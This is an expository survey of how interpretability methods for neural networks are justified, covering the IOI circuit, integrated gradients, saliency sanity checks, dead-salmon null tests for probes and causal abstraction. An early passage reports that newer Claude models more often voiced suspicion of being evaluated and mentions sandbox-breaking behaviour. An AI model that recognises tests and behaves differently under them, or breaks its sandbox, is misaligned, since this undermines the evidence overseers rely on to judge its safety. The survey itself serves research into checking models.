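# Theoretical grounding of interpretability methods for neural networks

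## What interpretability methods claim, and what a justification would have to show

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. Nobody designs those computations by hand. They result from training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The review also lists as an open problem that current methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. A theoretical grounding would be an argument that a method's output must be right under stated conditions. Most methods were instead adopted because their results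 looked right.

Developers already use these methods when they assess whether a model is safe. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document published alongside the model), Anthropic reported experimenting with three of them in its alignment assessment: sparse autoencoder features (directions in a network's internal states, found by training a second network), attribution graphs (maps of which features influence which) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on interpretability research. It also reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other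 recent Claude model. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence, and the assessment depends more on what researchers find inside the model.

### What a transformer computes

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it has only 12 layers.

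The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. Each layer then adds something to that vector, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention heads do the part of the adding that moves information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it (its attention pattern), mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time through a row of neurons, simple units that each compute a single number. For layer i, then,

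xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ) + mᵢ

where xᵢ is the residual stream, hᵢⱼ is the output of head j and mᵢ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary; a higher logit means a higher probability. An activation is any number or vector that some part of the network produces along the way on a given input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with every prompt.

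Sharkey and colleagues caution that heads and neurons are poor units for dividing up a network, even though they look natural because their contributions add up. A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

### Four kinds of claim

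Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Researchers can make claims of very different strength about how it does this.

An attribution claim is about which parts of the input mattered for a particular output, for example that the first "Mary" and the second "John" did. Attribution methods support such a claim by giving each token an importance score.

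An encoding claim is about what the activations contain, for example that the activation at the second "John" carries the information that this name is a repeat. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property from the activation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the weakness of this evidence with an analogy. If block letters that spell a word are thrown into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use that information. Likewise, a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network does not use.

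A circuit claim says which subset of the network's components and connections carries out the task. An algorithm claim also says what the intermediate steps mean, for example, that the network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. If true, an algorithm claim is the most useful of the four, because it predicts the effect of changing a step.

Claims about circuits and algorithms are causal, so testing them requires intervention. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, an average or some other fixed value. Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, runs it on "The capital of Germany is", then repeats the Germany run with one component's activation replaced by its stored value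 from the France run. If the output shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information the answer depends on.

Behind both techniques is a picture of the network as a structural causal model, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out explicitly. Such a model consists of variables Vᵢ, each computed from its direct causes PAᵢ and possibly an outside input Uᵢ:

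Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

together with a probability distribution over the outside inputs. In a network the variables are the activations, the functions are the layers' operations, and the inputs are prompts. An intervention, written do(Vᵢ = v), swaps the formula for Vᵢ with the constant v and leaves every other formula alone. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching are all interventions of this form and differ only in the choice of v.

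The distribution over prompts is part of the model, so a circuit found on sentences about Mary and John describes the network on such sentences. Extending the finding to other text requires further argument. Experimenters can set any activation to any value and rerun the computation, so the effect of ablating one head is well defined. But this effect alone does not establish that the mechanism is located in that head, because another part of the network may be able to perform the same function.

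### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned the Mary-and-John sentence into the best-known worked example of a circuit. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. (The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary; the average probability of the correct name was 49%.)

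They searched backwards from the output using a refinement of patching they called path patching. It replaces one head's activation with its value on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names and holds all other heads at their original values, so the change reaches a chosen target only by direct routes. A large fall in the logit difference indicates that a route matters. They repeated the search from each newly found group of heads and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

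In the example, Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and add a signal about its position. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which detect repeated sequences, produce a similar signal in another way. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that the Name Mover Heads pay to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's score for the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the regular ones are ablated.

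Some of the evidence for individual roles is strong. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights of the three Name Mover Heads, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the S-Inhibition Heads with activations from sentences in which the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both were altered. The resulting logit difference came close to

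2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

with each term at 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one (identity is 0 when the name is unrelated). With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16: the model now preferred "John" about as firmly as it had preferred "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. They used averages because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads compensated, so a small ablation effect does not show that a component was idle. To test completeness, they ablated the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still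 agreed. They agreed when the heads were chosen at random or by whole class, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. A naive circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. The naive circuit was therefore more faithful, and only the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes counted against it.

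The analysis also includes the MLPs without explaining them. GPT-2 small can still do the task if any single MLP after the first is removed, but it fails if all of them are removed.

The circuit did yield a prediction that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", came between the introduction of the two names and John's gift, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts and 0.4% on control passages with an extra "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the earlier circuit work.

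### How a claim can fail

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for running many statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that study and runs a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. An uncorrected analysis finds activations in the untrained network that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

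The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. Whoever proposes one has to choose the questions q, the admissible explanations e and a measure of error D. The quality of an explanation is then its average error,

L(e) = E[D(q(network), answer of e to q)]

where lower is better. For the IOI circuit the admissible explanations are sets of heads, the question is what the model outputs with all other heads ablated, and the error is the gap in logit difference. The paper separates four failures, and each can occur without the others.

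- **Estimation error** comes from the particular sample, random seed or settings: a second batch of prompts yields a different list of heads. Minor experimental choices do change the circuits that discovery methods return.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction that encodes a property and the network stores the property in some other form.
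- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose two components A and B each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with A alone, one with B alone and one with both are then all perfectly faithful.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when, for instance, a researcher reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes the property.

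More data fixes estimation error, but it doesn't settle which circuit explains the "A or B" network. Preferring small circuits doesn't settle this either, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Intervening on the components does settle it. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which a circuit containing only B fails to predict. Only the circuit with both components passes every such test. These tests work here because we already know where the two routes are. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is an unsolved problem.

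*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that non-identifiability is the deepest of the four problems and that it affects most common interpretability tasks. The paper supports this with a survey of reported failures and a proof for the two-component example, which make the general claim plausible but don't establish it for any given method. The paper seems right that researchers need evidence ruling out the alternatives before they say which algorithm a trained network implements, even if they believe it implements a particular one whether or not current evidence can identify it.

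### Six questions for a method

A justification must address all four failures and hold beyond the example that suggested the method. These requirements raise six questions, and the IOI circuit shows that we can't assume a satisfactory answer to any of them.

1. Is the claimed object defined? Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a set of components plus a rule for ablating the rest. Other researchers build circuits out of features, and the same word then refers to a different object.
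2. Is it unique? The naive circuit with half the heads was at least as faithful.
3. How uncertain is the estimate? The figure of 87% is a single number. A range over resampled prompts, or a set of circuits that fit about equally well, would tell a reader more.
4. Would a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism, give the same result? The choice of null matters. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the token embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether the property was already present in the words.
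5. Does the claim hold on new inputs? On the passages that repeat both names, the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis does not cover.
6. Can anyone check it at scale? A full test of completeness means trying every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million of them, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Their preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of those heads attended to neither name.

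## Saliency maps and probes tested on untrained networks

Attribution claims were among the first in interpretability to be formalized. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network that computes a function F of n inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The researcher picks an input x and a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x) relative to the baseline.

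Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct attribution scores. If a method highlights pixels that look irrelevant, either the network relies on those pixels or the method is wrong, and the picture is the same in both cases. Deleting the highlighted pixels to see whether the network's output score drops doesn't settle the question, because the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in every empirical test they could think of, so they turned to axioms, properties that any attribution method should have.

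### Axioms and integrated gradients

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats two axioms as fundamental. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes) violates this. For example, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output differs by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so x gets zero attribution.

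The other axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input, even if they compute it differently. Two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate this axiom because they replace the gradients in backpropagation with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold.

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, satisfies both:

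IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

That is, move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the gradient for feature i along the way, and multiply by the distance that feature i travelled. In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The result also satisfies an axiom called completeness, which says that the attributions add up to the total change in output:

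Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For example, let F(x₁, x₂) be the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The points on the straight line between them are (α, 3α), so x₁ is the smaller coordinate and the gradient is (1, 0) all the way. Feature x₁ gets 1 × 1 = 1 and x₂ gets 3 × 0 = 0, which add up to F(1, 3) − F(0, 0) = 1, as they should.

The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, gives a different answer. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. In this example, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so the feature switched second gets all the credit. Each feature therefore averages ½, and the attributions again add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

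A uniqueness theorem shows that, among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path from baseline to input, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. The restriction to a single path is necessary because averages over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, can satisfy the same axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) continues the search for lists of axioms that only one method can satisfy.

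The attribution depends on the baseline, and no axiom determines which baseline to use. If the function and the input (1, 3) stay the same but the baseline is (1, 0), x₁ never changes, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets the full credit of 1. Every axiom still holds. Yet at (1, 3), a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small change in x₂ has no effect, which is the reverse of what most people would infer from the attribution.

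An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if they use different mechanisms. Its attributions therefore can't be evidence for claims about which circuit or algorithm a network uses.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is an attribution displayed as an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods, and they proposed two experiments to use instead. In one, they re-initialised a trained network's weights at random, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In the other, they trained the same architecture on images with shuffled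 labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, both passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that uses no network or training data.

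Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution changed little, but the correlation between the original and new signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happens because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, that factor is the image itself, so bright pixels stand out whatever the gradient is.

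The plain gradient violates an axiom but passes the randomisation test, while integrated gradients satisfies the axioms but only partly passes the test. These results are compatible because the axioms and the test both supply necessary conditions, and a method can meet either one and still mislead.

The result of the randomisation test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks built from images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. A method that fails the test on ordinary photographs may therefore not fail it on other data.

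### What a user can infer from an attribution

People usually consult attributions to learn how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little. For example, they may want to know whether a bank's model would be more likely to approve a loan if the applicant's income were higher, or whether a classifier reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can't be relied on to answer such questions.

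The theorem covers any method that is linear and complete in the sense above. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP is a widely used method that computes Shapley values by averaging over subsets of features, usually with the training data as its baseline.

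The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough. For any local behaviour the user might want to test, it must contain models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), satisfy this. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them.

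Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each measured on the worst model compatible with the hypothesis. The theorem is that

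specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every rule the user could adopt. Now consider someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the null with a fixed probability τ. This person's specificity is 1 − τ and sensitivity is τ, so the two sides are equal. "No better than guessing" means exactly this. It is a statement about guarantees over a whole class of models, and it leaves open how often attributions mislead on the networks people actually train.

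The proof is short for one feature and a single baseline point x′, because completeness alone then fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′). Two functions can have the same value at x, with one rising and the other falling there, and then bend well away from x so that they also agree at x′. They have the same attribution but give opposite answers to the user's question about behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any number of features, any local behaviour and any attribution value.

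The theorem doesn't rule out that training avoids such awkward functions, so the paper also examines typical cases. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 contradicts the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. The paper then reports experiments on ten networks, none of them language models, trained on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, the experiments compared what the attributions implied with what happened when the features were varied. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of x, such as the gradient, did much better. On images no method clearly beat guessing, although the features there were single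 pixels, which is a harsh test because few users care about one pixel.

This mistaken inference occurs in applied work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may still be true, but the theorem shows that Shapley values near zero don't justify it.

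Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether the output reacts to a feature, change the feature and look. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random queries there are no false alarms, and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features considered together. For ten features, such as ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That is practical for a small classifier, but hardly for every question about a large model.

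*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear.

### A significance test for probes

Researchers have often judged probes against random guessing. This baseline is too weak, because probes on an untrained network can also beat it. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a probe trained on those vectors can learn which words tend to occur in favourable reviews. The probe would then predict sentiment well even though the network had learned nothing about it.

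*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to replace guessing with a null model and to compute a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis were true. The procedure is short:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Build B null networks, for example by drawing fresh random weights for the same architecture.
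3. Run the whole method again on each of them, including the training of a new probe, and record the scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The added 1s keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B, but they also limit how small p can be. With 20 null networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a result at the customary 0.05 level. With 100 the smallest possible p is 1/101, about 0.0099.

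The paper adds that when all the weights are random, no dead-salmon artefacts can remain. This claim is too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05, up to one true null in twenty still comes out as significant, and a researcher who probes all 12 layers of BERT is running 12 tests. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer would need p below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

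The paper applies the test to three kinds of published probing result, each time with B = 100 and tenfold cross-validation. Tenfold cross-validation fits the probe on nine tenths of the data and scores it on the rest, repeating this so that each tenth is used once for scoring.

The first is sentiment in BERT, tested on 1,000 IMDb film reviews. For each layer, a linear probe predicts whether a review is positive or negative from the average of its token activations. The probe's accuracy is well above chance at every layer of the trained network, but at no layer is it statistically distinguishable from its accuracy on randomly re-initialised networks. The gap between trained and random networks widens towards the later layers, and a larger sample might well show a significant difference, so BERT may still have a representation of sentiment. The experiment shows that the probe's accuracy alone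 is not evidence that training produced such a representation.

The part-of-speech probe labels each token as a noun, verb and so on, using 500 sentences from a standard corpus. Accuracy peaks in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. When the baseline is a random network, only the results for those middle layers remain significant, and the effects are much smaller than against a baseline of always choosing the most common label. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes with the word's identity and survives random layers. Training's contribution is therefore how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on the random one.

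The last experiment repeats one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had reported that language models represent the locations of places. It uses Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A linear regression predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name, and the score is R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the regression accounts for. The null networks keep the trained token embeddings but have random weights in all the later blocks. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks lower this to about 0.38 at the last layer, whereas the trained blocks raise it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scores about 25 standard deviations above the null.

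The gap of 25 standard deviations reflects both how far the trained network is ahead of the random ones and how little the random ones differ from one another. The later layers add a modest amount of R² to what the embeddings supply. Pythia's embeddings are themselves trained, so their contribution isn't due to chance. The experiment isolates what the layers above the embeddings contribute, and a null with random embeddings would have measured something else.

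### Choosing the null

The meaning of a significant p-value depends on the null used. Options include a network with fully random weights and one with random blocks above trained embeddings. Re-initialising a single block tests what training contributed in that block, and partly trained checkpoints show whether the property was already present earlier in training.

With shuffled labels the network remains fully trained, and only the pairing between inputs and labels is random. A probe that beats this null has found a real relation between activations and labels, so its score isn't due to overfitting. But a probe on a random network could beat it too, since words and their parts of speech are related whatever the weights are. (Adebayo and colleagues shuffled labels for a different purpose. They retrained the whole network on them, whereas here only the probe sees them.)

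Rotating the activations by a random orthogonal matrix preserves all distances and angles but mixes the individual neurons. An ordinary linear probe scores the same before and after, because its weights can rotate with the data. This null therefore can't test whether a layer encodes a property. It is the right null for a claim that a particular neuron encodes the property, since that claim should fail once the neurons are mixed.

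These checks take little compute. Rotations and shuffled labels reuse stored activations, and testing with random weights requires no retraining of the network. Similar checks have raised doubts about other methods, since sparse autoencoders yield plausible features on random transformers and searches for causal abstractions can fit random networks. Shi and colleagues had already devised similar hypothesis tests for circuits.

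### Encoded, used and unique

If a probe passes with the strictest null available, the property is present in the activations because of training. The network may still not use it, since training could have produced the information as a by-product of something else. Establishing use requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, for instance, removes the information a probe relies on from the activations and then measures whether the network's behaviour changes.

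Passing the test also doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because random networks are only one of many rival explanations. If a network tracked only which country a place is in, or which language its name comes from, a regression could still predict coordinates fairly well. The p-value would be just as small, but "the model represents latitude and longitude" would be a poor description of what the network had learned.

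*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. The main problem for probes and attributions is underspecification, where many different explanations fit the same observations. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are admissible, for example by limiting the probe's complexity. The main problem for ablations and circuits is overdetermination, as in the "A or B" network, and the remedy is a richer set of interventions. The distinction is useful because the remedies aren't interchangeable. For example, using a simpler probe doesn't address the problem of backup heads.

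### Explanations as descriptive statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) draw a more modest conclusion from such failures in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They view an explanation as a statistic, like a mean or a median. Just as a mean reduces a distribution to one number, an explanation method takes a function, a data distribution and sometimes a particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. Integrated gradients and SHAP fit this definition, as do a model's error rate, fairness measures and the output of a probe.

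Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. The error rate has an interpretation because a low rate means the model will probably label the next example correctly. They argue that most feature attributions lack one. Different attribution methods are all described as measuring "importance" but give very different results, so they can't all be formalising the same concept.

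Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that could show that a statistic has an interpretation. One shows that independent attempts at a definition are equivalent, as happened with computability, where Turing machines and two other formalisms all picked out the same functions. The other lists the properties that any acceptable definition must have and proves that only one candidate has them. Attribution methods fail by the first standard. The axioms for integrated gradients attempt to meet the second, but in the worked example above, two methods satisfy the axioms and divide the credit differently. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also shows that completeness, which sounds like an obvious requirement, makes it harder to answer the questions that users bring.

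Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can help here. People choose between the mean and the median by knowing what each one measures, not by scoring both on sample distributions. Bordt and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a method state which specific questions it can answer, and they expect that no single statistic will capture broad concepts such as trust. Their view also covers the interpretability of a network's internals. They think some probes already meet the standard because they read out a property with a clear meaning.

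This standard is sensible for claims about what activations contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts it for questions that observation can answer, but objects that many interpretability claims are causal, such as "this component carries out this step". Describing the network's activations without intervening on them, however accurately, doesn't settle causal claims.

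## Causal abstraction as a definition of what a network computes

Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense we already know all the causal facts about a network, because anyone with the weights can compute every activation on every input. We lack an explanation that people can understand, and an understandable algorithm doesn't help if it is unrelated to what happens inside the network. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains, which are much harder to measure and manipulate than networks.

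### Algorithms, alignments and interchange interventions

The hypothesised algorithm is itself a structural causal model, usually called the high-level causal model. It has input, output and inner variables. For example, an algorithm might take three numbers a, b and c, compute s = a + b, and then output s + c. Its only inner variable is s.

An alignment specifies which activations correspond to which variable. In the definition that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses, it divides the network's activations into cells, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything the algorithm ignores. Each variable also gets a function that translates the activations in its cell into a value. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention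 i in the permitted set,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

where ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction of this kind combines three simplifications: it ignores some variables, merges several variables into one, and merges several values into one. In the example, a group of neurons might become the single variable s, and slightly different activations might all count as s = 3.

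An interchange intervention takes the new value from a run on another input. On a base input of, say, (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. On a source input of (4, 5, 6), s is 9. Putting this 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then runs the network on both inputs and patches the activations that supposedly encode s from the source run into the base run. If the network implements the algorithm and the alignment is right, it must output 12.

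An output of 12 doesn't show which sum the activations carry, because each of the three numbers rises by 3 from base to source. Activations that carried b + c, for example, would also give 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A source of (4, 7, 13) distinguishes the hypotheses, because the output is then 14 if the activations carry a + b, 19 if they carry a + c and 21 if they carry b + c. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a causal abstraction is only "as strong as" the set of interventions for which it holds.

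Researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score must be compared with a baseline, because guessing already gets about 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

### Distributed alignment search

So far the cells have been sets of neurons, but a network may spread a variable over several neurons that also carry other information. Suppose a layer has two neurons,

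h₁ = s + 2c and h₂ = 2s − c

and the rest of the network outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals s + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the activations (9, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (21, 12). Swapping in the first neuron alone changes the output to 13.2, and swapping in the second alone changes it to 7.8. Neither neuron encodes s, yet the network plainly computes with it. The variable lies along the direction (1, 2), since (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 = s. If the experimenter swaps only the component along that direction and leaves the perpendicular component alone, the activations become (15, 15) and the output is 12.

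An alignment map φ generalises this step. It is a one-to-one function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that each variable of the algorithm gets its own block of them. An interchange intervention then becomes

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the block for s taken from φ(h_source))

and the network continues its run from h′. Here φ only turns the axes. Researchers have mostly used maps of this type, which fit the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions or subspaces of activation space.

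In a large network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and others developed, finds it by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix as φ. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the axes and preserves all distances.
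3. Draw a base input, choose one or more inner variables to change, and draw a source input for each of them.
4. Run the algorithm with these changes and record its output as the target.
5. Run the network on the same inputs, swap the corresponding blocks of coordinates and finish the base run.
6. Adjust φ to make the target more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After many repetitions, measure IIA on interventions that played no part in the training.

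Later versions automate some of the choices. Boundless DAS learns how many coordinates to swap, and HyperDAS uses a second network to search for where the information is located.

DAS is thus a supervised method whose labels come from the hypothesis under test. It optimizes the map φ to make the network behave like the algorithm, so a high score may reflect the map rather than the network.

### One language for other methods

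Geiger and colleagues argue that most interpretability methods are special cases of causal abstraction. The usual theory covered only interventions that overwrite a variable or replace the function that computes it. They extend it to *interventionals*, which build a new function from the old one. Steering, for example, adds a fixed vector v to an activation to push the output in some direction. This replaces the function f with f + v, so the result still depends on what the network would have computed without steering. Interventionals can do almost anything, but Geiger and colleagues identify well-behaved classes that act like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables. This lets researchers treat a direction in activation space as a variable.

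In causal abstraction, activation patching is an interchange intervention. Mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component, tests a three-variable chain from input to component to output. In path patching, some of the values swapped in come from earlier interchange interventions. Integrated gradients and other methods that relate only inputs and outputs correspond to a two-variable chain with no inner step.

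Ablation and circuit analysis correspond to a model in which two variables share one effect, and Geiger and colleagues put causal scrubbing in this group too. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making changes that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is true. If some activations encode only s, then their values on (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) should be interchangeable, because 1 + 2 = 0 + 3. An experimenter can run the network on (1, 2, 3), substitute the activations from (0, 3, 8), and check that the output is still 6. Replacing an activation that the network ignores would also leave the output at 6, so the full procedure also resamples the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. DAS differs in that it usually tests for a predicted change in the output.

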